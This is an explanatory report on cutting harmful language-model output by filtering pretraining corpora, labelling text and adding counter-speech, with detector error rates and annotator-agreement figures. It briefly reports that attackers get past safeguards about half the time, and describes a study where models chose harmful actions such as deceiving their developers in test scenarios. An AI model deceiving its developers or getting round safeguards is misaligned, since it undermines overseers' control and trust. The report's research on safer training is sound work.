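# Reducing harmful language-model behaviour through training data: filtering corpora and adding counter-speech

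## How training text shapes a model's behaviour, and what can be changed in it

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words, most of them from the web. The web contains insults, threats, racist propaganda and instructions for doing harm, and the model picks these up too. One remedy is to change the corpus before training, by removing harmful text or adding text that disputes it. This is harder than it sounds, largely because the software that recognises harmful text makes mistakes, and makes more of them on some people's writing than on others'.

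### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the phrase "so long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase, and repeats the process with the longer phrase.

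During pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a real passage, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the actual token would get a higher probability next time. The loss measures the prediction error as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. In the example, the loss is 0.82 if the next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". The average loss over a whole text measures how badly the model predicts that kind of text. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale, as *e* raised to the average loss. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four tokens at every step has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

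This procedure treats whatever the writer wrote as the right answer, whether the text is good or bad. If a slur often comes right after the name of a minority in the corpus, the model gives the slur a high probability after that name. Jurafsky and Martin give a milder case: a model that repeatedly meets "The professor said that he" may come to link professors with men. Because the model generates text by random sampling, even an unlikely continuation appears eventually. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) sampled from five models without a prompt and found that each could be expected to produce a toxic sample within about a hundred tries. Toxic here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

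### GPT-2 and a model trained on C4

Much of the text in these corpora comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a series of web snapshots under the same name, each with billions of pages. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a cleaned English extract from these snapshots. Its makers used a list of offensive words to remove text. Wollowski (2025), in *Large Language Models*, puts C4 at 156 billion tokens. The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, combines 22 smaller collections, including scientific papers, books, computer code and web pages.

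OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on none of these. It built its own corpus from about 8 million pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. OpenAI blocked some offensive Reddit communities, but Gehman and colleagues still traced at least 40,000 of the documents to a pro-Trump forum that Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 to a white-nationalist forum that it had banned.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared GPT-2 with a model they had trained on C4 at DeepMind. The comparison used Perspective API, a detector from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is toxic. A higher score means that a text is more likely to be toxic, not necessarily that it is more severe. By this measure, 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's corpus were toxic (scoring 0.5 or more), against 0.6% in C4. GPT-2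 also produced toxic text more often. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted samples was 0.33 for GPT-2 and 0.16 for the C4 model, which works out at roughly 1.6% and 0.7% of single samples.

The two models differ in many other ways, so the difference in their output may not be due to the amount of toxic text in their training data. The C4 model has a different internal design and 1.4 billion parameters, over ten times as many as the small version of GPT-2 that supplied the other figures. The corpora also differ in subject and source, and a sevenfold difference in toxic documents goes with only a twofold difference in toxic output.

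Gehman and colleagues had already run a more controlled test, in which only the training text varied. They trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents, once on toxic ones and once on non-toxic ones. The table shows the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 samples.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Model trained on C4 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
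| GPT-2, further trained on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2, further trained on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The first column is strong evidence that training text drives toxic output. But in the last column, where the prompts are toxic, the C4 model's advantage over GPT-2 almost disappears, and even the GPT-2 that had extra training on non-toxic text produces something toxic more often than not. Perspective's errors also affect every figure.

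### Three places to intervene

A developer can act on the training data, on the model after pretraining, or on the finished system while people use it.

The middle option is post-training. The developer shows the pretrained model many examples of instructions with good responses, then pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one, and rewards it for producing the preferred kind. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that declines to write a threat. It works in ordinary use, but determined people get around it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers get past current safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts.

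Checks at the time of use are separate from the model itself. For example, a guardrail model screens each prompt and answer and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them. They also protect only systems run by their developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can leave the filter off.

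The effects of changing the training data stay with the model wherever it is used, but mistakes can be slow to find and fix. A developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that the developer may then have to train again from scratch.

Bengio and colleagues report emerging evidence that removing text works better against complex harms, such as help with building weapons, than against simple ones like offensive text. A likely reason is that building a weapon requires specialised knowledge, which a filter can withhold, whereas an insult needs only a few common words. If so, filtering for toxicity should mainly reduce how often a model produces abuse unprovoked and have less effect on what it produces under pressure, which is close to the pattern in the table.

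In practice, developers combine the three. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company filters hate speech and adult content out of its web text and later trains for safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the corpus, followed by a separate round of safety training. The report mentions detection tailored to individual harms only as a plan for future models, so a current developer's data filtering can still be fairly coarse.

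### Four things to do with harmful text

The usual choice is to remove harmful text, often crudely. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the common practice as simple rules that drop certain web addresses and explicit profanity. Most filters delete whole documents, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens. Using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they found that this suppressed the unwanted ability as well as document filtering did and damaged the model's other abilities less.

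If the detector gives a score, the developer has to pick a threshold and remove text that scores above it. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes a comment that scores 0.7 and keeps one that scores 0.3; at 0.2, it removes both. A false positive is harmless text that the filter removes, such as the sentence "I'm a gay man". A false negative is harmful text that it keeps, such as a page of polite, slur-free propaganda against immigrants. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

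Filters can make large errors. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) asked eleven evaluators at Cohere to read samples of the text their filter had marked for deletion and for keeping. Of the text marked for deletion, 83% was harmless and only 9% was harmful. Another 6% discussed or opposed the views the filter was meant to catch. Of the text marked for keeping, 0.66% was harmful, which is not negligible because far more text was kept than deleted.

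Filtering training data can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Ngo and colleagues trained two small models, one on unfiltered text and one on text filtered with a word list, and tested both on a standard benchmark. Perplexity was 73.12 for the unfiltered model and 80.44 for the filtered one. Some of the benchmark's sentences contained words from the list, but removing them did not close the gap.

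Developers can keep harmful text in the corpus with a label marking it as harmful. The model can then still learn from abusive language, which matters because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, models trained on toxicity-filtered data are worse at detecting toxicity. When the model is used, the developer puts the label for harmless text before the prompt. This did little in an early test by Gehman and colleagues. GPT-2's toxicity figure fell from 0.33 to 0.26 without a prompt, and from 0.88 to 0.84 with toxic prompts. However, they added the labels only in a short extra round of training, long after the model had learned from unlabelled text.

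The lightest form of **rewriting** is redaction, which blanks out a name or an address. A heavier form turns an abusive complaint into a civil one. An even heavier form creates a new document that reports the harmful claim and surrounds it with criticism and context. Rewriting keeps whatever was useful in the original, but it requires running a language model over every passage and trusting the result.

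Developers can leave harmful text in the corpus and add counter-speech, which consists of non-hostile replies that dispute or defuse it. They aim to change what tends to follow a hateful statement in the corpus, and so what the model predicts after one.

Some of the best evidence that adding text can work better than removing it comes from related research on what models learn from text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying only the text about AI systems. They then tested each model on scenarios where an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Leaving the web text unfiltered and adding artificial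 documents about AIs that behave well, which made up about 1% of the total, reduced it to 9%.

The researchers had generated those documents around the test questions themselves, which inflates the last figure. But on 1,503 questions they had held back, the rate still fell from 40% to 6% with the added documents, and to 22% with filtering. The advantage remained after identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The same approach may not work for hate speech, because a story about a well-behaved machine gives the model a role to imitate, while a reply to a bigot does something different.

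### The order of the work

Each of these options depends on earlier decisions. A developer first has to define what counts as harmful, because every detector applies someone's definition, and then choose a detector to run over a corpus too large for anyone to read. The developer then sets a threshold and checks whose writing the filter removes, paying particular attention to African American English and text that mentions minority groups. Dangerous knowledge needs separate filters. Someone then has to write the counter-speech, and experiments have to show whether training on it, or on rewritten and labelled text, changes the model. Finally, the developer tests the finished model and discloses what was filtered. Outsiders can then judge how much the evidence supports.

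## Deciding what counts as harmful text

Harmful text can include an insult, a polite argument for racial hierarchy, pornography, a stranger's home address or instructions for making a poison. These share few features that software could detect.

Developers rarely explain which of these they set out to remove. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models. For ten of the models, they found no mention of any method for filtering harmful text. Other reports were vague. In its report on the Gemma models, for example, Google says only that it removed "harmful or low-quality content" with simple rules and classifiers. Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters over the same web text and found that they removed quite different things. A developer who uses an existing filter is therefore choosing which harm to target, perhaps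 without noticing.

### Toxicity, hate and other harms

Toxicity and hate speech overlap, but neither contains the other. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) write that toxicity covers rude or unreasonable language in general, while hate speech targets people for protected characteristics such as race or religion. For example, "Your recipe is garbage and so are you" is toxic but not hateful, while antisemitic conspiracy theories are hateful even though they often contain no slurs.

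Researchers also use the same words for different things. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), "toxic" means vulgar or profane, whether or not the text abuses anyone, so "holy shit, it works" would count. Filtering by that definition might suit a children's website, but it would remove a lot of harmless text from a general corpus. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) examined 135 datasets for detecting hate speech and related abuse. They found that 17% came with no definition, 53% borrowed one and 30% had their own. Two datasets may therefore use the label "hate" for different things, in which case a detector trained on both learns from inconsistent labels.

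Hate without swearing is especially easy to miss. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, call it implicit hate: coded or indirect language that disparages a protected group. They collected tweets from American hate groups and their followers and sorted the implicit hate into six types:

- grievance, which casts the majority as the real victims of racism
- incitement, which includes praise for hate groups and their ideologies
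- claims that a group is inferior, such as "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white"
- irony that demeans a group
- stereotypes and misinformation, including Holocaust denial
- threats, including threats to take away a group's rights

Other harms do not depend on tone. Pornography does not have to be rude to anyone. A home address is harmful because of what a reader might do with it, and instructions for making a poison are more dangerous if they are accurate. A toxicity filter is not designed to catch any of these.

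### What Perspective's definition leaves out

Much of the research on filtering uses Perspective API's definition of toxicity as rudeness that is likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down after December 31, 2026. The definition will remain in use because other detectors were trained on Jigsaw's data, including Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most used open alternative.

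The definition of toxicity as language likely to drive someone out of a discussion was written for comment threads. It makes little sense for most of a pretraining corpus, which consists of other kinds of text, such as encyclopedia articles. Even on social media, the link between toxicity and leaving is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, so some toxic content evidently keeps people reading.

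The people who labelled Perspective's training data also used a looser rule than the published one. The published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labellers needed only one of the two. Under the looser rule, blunt but useful criticism could count as toxic even if it would not drive anyone away.

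Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. A slur therefore gets the same score whether the writer belongs to the group it targets or not. Perspective's definition of toxicity also leaves out some serious harms. Welbl and colleagues mention incorrect medical information, disinformation that misleads voters, and biases that show up only across many texts, such as the association of professors with men.

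Besides toxicity, Perspective API scores text for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content, according to *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. A developer worried about hate could use the identity attack score, which matches that concern more closely than the toxicity score. However, Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw defines each attribute in a single sentence and does not explain how the attributes relate to toxicity as a whole.

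### Text about harm and text that does harm

Historical and medical writing can share vocabulary with text that a developer wants to remove. A history of lynching has to describe racist murders and may quote the killers' slurs, which also appear in posts that abuse a neighbour. A medical page on self-harm has to name the injuries it describes.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, deal with this by sorting web pages into three classes for each of five kinds of harm. "Safe" pages have nothing to do with the harm. "Topical" pages discuss it neutrally or critically, as the history and medical pages do. "Toxic" pages promote or commit it, as the abusive post does. This definition of "toxic" is broader than Perspective's, since it includes a politely written guide to fraud. Because each harm is classified separately, a page can be topical for one and toxic for another.

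| Harm | Topical page | Toxic page |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | A history of riots and protests | Promotion of racial hatred |
| Ideological harm | An article on why some people think the earth is flat | Health disinformation |
| Sexual content | Clinical advice on sexual health | Graphic sexual exploitation |
| Illegal activities | An introduction to ethical hacking | A guide to buying drugs on the dark web |
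| Self-inflicted harm | Guidelines for treating eating disorders | Tips on how to vomit without being heard |

Mendu and colleagues had a language model apply the scheme to a million pages from each of three collections. In C4, it classed 6.8% of pages as topical and 2.1% as toxic. For hate and violence alone, the figures were 2.8% and 0.3%. A filter that removed every C4 page about hate and violence would delete about nine legitimate pages for each harmful one. This ratio is rough because the language model made many mistakes in this category.

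Many of those mistakes involved pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it. A news story may consist largely of quotations from a racist speech, and a labeller has to work out why they are quoted. The scheme also depends heavily on intent, which works better for hate than for dangerous knowledge. An ethical hacking tutorial may teach the same technique as a criminal's guide, and a reader can misuse it even if the author meant well. Mendu and colleagues acknowledge that their categories also ignore harms specific to a culture. For example, a page recommending head massages could offend people who regard the head as sacred.

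### How far people agree

Even with a definition in hand, people label the same text differently. Welbl and colleagues asked 49 raters to judge text written by language models, with at least three raters for each sample. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

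An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the raters agree no more than they would if someone had shuffled their answers among the texts. To calculate it, the researchers counted "not toxic" as 0, "not sure" as 0.5, and both "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1. The disagreement between two ratings was the difference between their numbers. For text from their standard model, alpha was 0.49, so the raters disagreed about half as much as they would by chance.

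The instructions told raters to choose "not sure" when in doubt, yet they did so only about 1% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who had each picked a side. Some of it came from questions that the instructions left open. Raters did not know what to do with:

- neutral reports of war or crime
- toxic statements quoted in order to dispute them
- satire
- discriminatory political opinions
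- rudeness towards Nazis
- reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves

Better instructions and more experienced labellers probably help. Two specialists at Microsoft, each with more than five years' experience, reached an alpha of 0.77 on the 491 web pages that Mendu and colleagues used to test their scheme. The texts and labels were different, so the gap between 0.49 and 0.77 can't be attributed to expertise alone. Training also doesn't remove all disagreement. ElSherief and colleagues gave three research assistants seven practice rounds on the types of implicit hate. Their agreement on a similar scale was 0.61 at first and 0.55 halfway through the work.

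Wang and colleagues contrast two ways to handle such disagreement. Descriptive labelling asks annotators for their own views, while prescriptive labelling asks them to apply a written rule. The descriptive approach is better for finding out who objects to what, but a filter needs the prescriptive one at some point because it must either keep a text or remove it. A rule still reflects the values of whoever wrote it, and it can quickly become outdated. Meta and X, for instance, have both changed their policies on transphobic speech.

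### Weighing the harm of keeping against the harm of removing

In most labelling tasks, annotators judge whether a text is harmful, but filtering requires deciding whether the corpus is better off without it. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students read 500 sentences from Common Crawl and decided whether to remove each one. They could then describe any harm that might result from keeping the sentence or from removing it.

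They gave the same answer on 85% of the decisions. That sounds high, but two people who both keep nearly everything will agree most of the time without paying any attention to the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The students' kappa was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. Their actual agreement was a little under halfway between that level and perfect agreement. If both were equally ready to remove text, these figures imply that they agreed to remove about 45 of the 500 sentences and disagreed on 75, so they agreed much more on what to keep than on what to remove.

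The researchers grouped the written reasons into categories. The table shows the main ones, with the number of sentences for each.

| Subject | Harm if kept | Sentences | Harm if removed | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as commodities | 41 | Makes sex workers less visible | 22 |
| Race | Objectifies people by race | 32 | Leaves a group less represented | 37 |
| Politics | Spreads a slanted account | 17 | Loses a political viewpoint | 54 |
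| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Loses practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Spreads hate or discrimination | 14 | Loses first-person testimony | 16 |

The most common worry was losing practical information, such as a sentence about how clinicians scrape a wart to examine it, which one of the filters had flagged. Hate speech, which many filters target, was the least common reason for removal here. The decisions were not always consistent. An advertisement for webcam performers was marked for removal because it objectified sex workers, while one for call girls in Hyderabad was marked to keep because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

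Overall, the annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged, which shows that a text can meet a detector's definition of harm and still be worth keeping. This figure is not an estimate of the filters' error rate. There were only two annotators, and the researchers deliberately chose a large share of sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the sample has far more disputed cases than a filter would normally process. The annotators also did not necessarily consider the sentences they kept harmless, since they could see some harm in a sentence and still think that removing it would be worse.

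### A labelling guide for two purposes

Whether to keep or remove a text depends on what the model is for. The table gives the decision for five invented texts, first for a general-purpose assistant and then for a tool that helps moderators recognise abuse.

| Text | General-purpose assistant | Moderation tool |
|---|---|---|
| A history of lynching that quotes slurs from newspapers of the time | Keep. The model needs to know about racist violence. | Keep and label "not abusive". The tool needs examples of slurs in legitimate use. |
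| A clinic's page on treating self-harm | Keep. Without such pages, the model may give worse advice to people at risk. | Keep and label "not abusive", so that the tool does not flag every mention of self-harm. |
| A post that calls a neighbour a racial slur and tells him to get out | Remove. It teaches the model little except how to abuse someone. | Keep and label "abusive". |
| A polite post arguing that immigrants are criminals by nature | Remove as implicit hate, but keep posts that only argue for less immigration. | Keep and label "implicit hate". Keyword searches miss this kind. |
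| A calm post giving a woman's address and the time she walks home | Remove, or blank out the details. | Replace the details with invented ones and label "private information". |

The fourth text is likely to cause the most arguments. In the study by Stranisci and colleagues, one sentence accused the Democrats of using asylum to bring in foreigners as voters. It was marked to keep as a political viewpoint, but a labeller using the six types of implicit hate could reasonably have called it misinformation that feeds a stereotype. A guide needs a written rule for such cases, with examples of both harmful and acceptable text.

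Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, list five points that a definition of hate speech should settle: which groups count as targets, whether it matters if a group is dominant in society, whether it matters who is speaking, what kind of negative statement qualifies, and what consequences the speech might have. For example, whether "men are trash" is hate speech or merely rude depends on the second point. The cases that confused Welbl and colleagues' raters make a good second checklist. Before anyone labels thousands of texts, it helps to have several people label a small batch separately and to rewrite the rules wherever they disagree.

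The developer should also plan for the strain on the labellers. In a survey by Welbl and colleagues, 62% of raters said at some point that the task had affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text. Raters could opt out or split their time between this and other tasks, and some opted out.

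## Choosing a detector, and what each kind gets wrong

Ten million pages are too many to label by hand, so software has to apply the labelling guide. The options range from a list of forbidden words to a large language model that classifies each page. Methods that take more computation usually handle context better, but all of them make mistakes. Because the great majority of web pages are harmless, even a filter with a low error rate can remove more harmless pages than harmful ones.

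### Precision, recall and rare harm

Recall is the share of harmful texts that a detector marks. Precision is the share of marked texts that are actually harmful. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector's precision, the share of the pages it removes that are actually harmful, also depends on how common harmful text is. Suppose a corpus has 10 million pages and 0.6% of them are harmful, the share of C4 that Perspective marked as toxic. A detector with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate (the share of harmless pages it marks) removes 54,000 of the 60,000 harmful pages. It also removes 198,800 of the 9,940,000 harmless ones, so only 21% of the pages it removes are harmful.

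The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| Harmful share | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful pages removed | Harmless pages removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 90% | 2% | 54,000 | 198,800 | 21% |
| 0.6% | 99% | 2% | 59,400 | 198,800 | 23% |
| 0.6% | 90% | 0.5% | 54,000 | 49,700 | 52% |
| 0.6% | 90% | 0.1% | 54,000 | 9,940 | 84% |
| 4% | 90% | 2% | 360,000 | 192,000 | 65% |

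Raising recall from 90% to 99% barely improves precision, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% more than doubles it. The last row is closer to raw Common Crawl, where Mendu and colleagues classified 4.1% of pages as toxic under their broader definition.

A detector's published precision applies only to text with the same proportion of harmful material as the test set. Harmful text is usually far more common in test sets than on the web, so precision on a real corpus is likely to be lower than the published figure.

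### Word lists

The makers of C4 deleted every page that contained a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the list was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Blocking too much does more harm in a corpus, where one word can remove a whole medical article, than in autocomplete, where it only withholds a suggestion.

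Dodge and colleagues released a version of C4 made without the list, which has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens in the standard version. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The average deleted page had about 1,400 tokens, and the average surviving page about 430, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word, whatever its subject.

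To see what the list had deleted, the researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The researchers advise against using blocklists on web corpora at all, partly because this list disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

Word lists also miss harmful text that avoids the listed words. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a list of offensive terms matched only 0.01% of the documents in C4, while a trained classifier marked 5.75% as toxic. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much harmful text remains. The word-list figure is low because C4's makers had already filtered with a similar list, and the classifier figure is probably too high because a single marked sentence was enough to count the whole document as toxic.

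How much a word list removes depends heavily on which words are on it. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared filters and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. Averaged over everyone in their data, C4's list of mainly sexual words removed about 2.6% of the mentions, a list of racist and misogynist slurs removed about 0.5%, and Perspective removed about 0.1%.

### Lists of sites

A developer can also filter by web address, without looking at the text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address.

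Some developers start from UT1, a set of lists that schools use to control internet access. Its adult list has about 3.7 million entries, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). The list also covers some social networks where users can post adult material. Blocking an entire network may be acceptable in a school, but developers who filter a corpus this way also lose all the network's harmless posts.

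*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) extended the UT1 blocklist with sites where more than a small share of pages contained a banned expression or the name of a dating site. The researchers favoured recall over precision and acknowledge that their list includes many harmless sites. It also blocks Wikipedia, because they planned to add its text from a separate copy. Anyone who reuses the list without checking it could end up with a corpus that lacks Wikipedia.

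For forums, the list can name communities instead of whole sites. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens that leaves out 26,123 Reddit communities. Reddit had banned some of them. Others were excluded because users had tagged more than 10% of their posts as unsuitable for work, so most posts in such a community could still be harmless.

Site lists work best against sites devoted to one kind of harmful material, such as pornography. They are much weaker against hate, because a racist comment can appear under an article on a respectable newspaper's site. They also miss new sites until somebody adds them.

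### Linear classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a fixed list. Linear classifiers need the least computation. A widely used one, fastText, represents each word as a list of numbers, averages these over the text and calculates a score from the average. In its basic form, each word raises or lowers the score by an amount that does not depend on its neighbours, so "idiot" has the same effect in "you're an idiot" as in "nobody should call him an idiot".

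Soldaini and colleagues trained two fastText classifiers for Dolma on online comments that Jigsaw had published with labels such as "threat", "insult" and "obscene". They counted a comment as harmful for the "hate" classifier if it had any label other than "obscene", and for the "NSFW" ("not safe for work") classifier if it was labelled "obscene". The second classifier therefore recognises obscene abuse but not sexual content in general, and a politely written erotic story could pass both.

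The Dolma filter deletes individual sentences, so a false alarm removes less text than it would with C4's list. It still makes odd mistakes, such as marking the sentence discussed earlier about examining a wart, which mentions scraping skin and tiny blood clots. This may be because such words appear more often in threats than in medical advice in the comments used to train the filter. Any classifier trained on comments can have this problem when a developer runs it on other kinds of text.

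### Larger neural classifiers

Larger classifiers process each word in context, so they can in principle distinguish an insult from a sentence that objects to one. How well they do this depends heavily on their training examples.

HateBERT shows how much a detector's performance depends on its training examples. It is a version of BERT, a text-analysis model Google released in 2018, trained further on about 43 million tokens from Reddit communities banned for abusive content (*Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech*, 2021). Its makers then tuned it on labelled datasets. When Mendu and colleagues tried HateBERT on web pages covering five kinds of harm, its recall was only 0.29 and its precision 0.63. After they trained the same model on web pages labelled for those harms, recall rose to 0.78 and precision to 0.85.

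Mendu and colleagues also built their own classifier, HarmFormer, from a model designed for longer texts. It has 149 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and takes in up to 1,024 tokens of a page. For each of the five harms, it classifies the page as safe, topical or toxic.

The researchers trained HarmFormer on 253,000 pages labelled by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They tested it against more of GPT-4o's labels, and separately tested GPT-4o against labels from two human experts. The table gives both sets of results for toxic pages.

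| Harm | HarmFormer: precision | HarmFormer: recall | GPT-4o: precision | GPT-4o: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Ideological harm | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Any harm | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

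HarmFormer had an overall F1 of 0.85, but on hate it missed more than half of the pages that GPT-4o had marked. Its accuracy against human labels could be lower still, since GPT-4o's labels were often wrong. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that only report on hateful statements or violence, the same kind of page that GPT-4o mislabelled. Some of the GPT-4o figures are uncertain because the expert-labelled set was small, with 43 toxic pages for hate and violence and just 12 for self-inflicted harm.

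*Safety Pretraining* (2025) combined two filters to miss fewer harmful pages. The researchers trained one on 10,000 examples labelled by experts, developed the other from 600,000 samples scored for safety, and used whichever score was higher. This catches more harmful text but also produces the false alarms of both filters. The trade-off makes more sense for them than for most developers because they rewrote harmful text to explain its dangers, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily remove the whole page from the corpus.

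### Perspective and what can replace it

Perspective is also a neural classifier. It covers 18 languages and has been free since 2017, which helped make it the standard detector in research. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study it and found several problems that matter for filtering.

Its scores are easy to misread because Jigsaw scaled them to a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in that dataset. In a corpus where only 0.6% of texts are toxic, the same score would mean a chance of about 5%, if the texts were otherwise similar.

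Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation leaves out. A developer who submitted whole web pages would have filtered them by their opening lines. Mendu and colleagues avoided this by splitting each page into 500-character pieces and using the highest score as the page's score. Even so, Perspective found only 51% of the toxic pages in their expert-labelled set, with a precision of 0.80.

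Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users a way to keep the old version. When other researchers rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The same threshold can therefore remove quite different text from one year to the next.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective typically misses implicit hate and wrongly flags reclaimed slurs and counter-speech. A toxicity filter may therefore delete counter-speech that was added to a corpus before filtering. Perspective can also be much weaker outside English. It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

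Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but with its shutdown only weeks away, it is no longer a realistic choice for a new project. Jigsaw stopped accepting usage requests after February and is not offering help with migration. No single tool has taken its place, and Hartmann and colleagues find faults in all the main candidates:

- Detoxify covers only seven languages and scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent.
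- OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are guardrail models that anyone can download. Users can supply their own written definition of harm, so results depend on how well they write it and whether they record the exact wording.

Some developers had already built their own substitute for Perspective. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a classifier trained on 320,000 of Jigsaw's examples to imitate it. The researchers compared the classifier's scores with Perspective's on 50,000 web documents. This test can show how closely the two agree, but a classifier that closely matches Perspective also reproduces its mistakes.

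Hartmann and colleagues recommend a downloadable model with a fixed version for new work. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so developers can still compare a new detector with Perspective after the shutdown.

### A language model's own likelihoods

Ngo and colleagues detected harmful text without labelled examples. They wrote short "trigger phrases" that sum up the views they wanted to remove, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race." They then used a language model to calculate how likely each phrase was to follow the opening of a web page. If white-supremacist propaganda is a likely continuation of a page, the page may well be propaganda too.

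The calculation uses the same next-token probabilities as training does. For a trigger phrase *t* with tokens t₁ to tₙ, and a document excerpt *d*, the log-likelihood is:

log p(t | d) = log p(t₁ | d) + log p(t₂ | d, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | d, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A score closer to zero means the phrase is more likely. After filtering with a word list, the researchers removed every document for which at least one trigger phrase scored above −4.0. This removed a further 3.7% of the data.

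The main advantage is that a developer only has to write a new sentence to target a new kind of propaganda. The method also finds different material from Perspective, which would have kept most of the removed documents at a threshold of 0.5.

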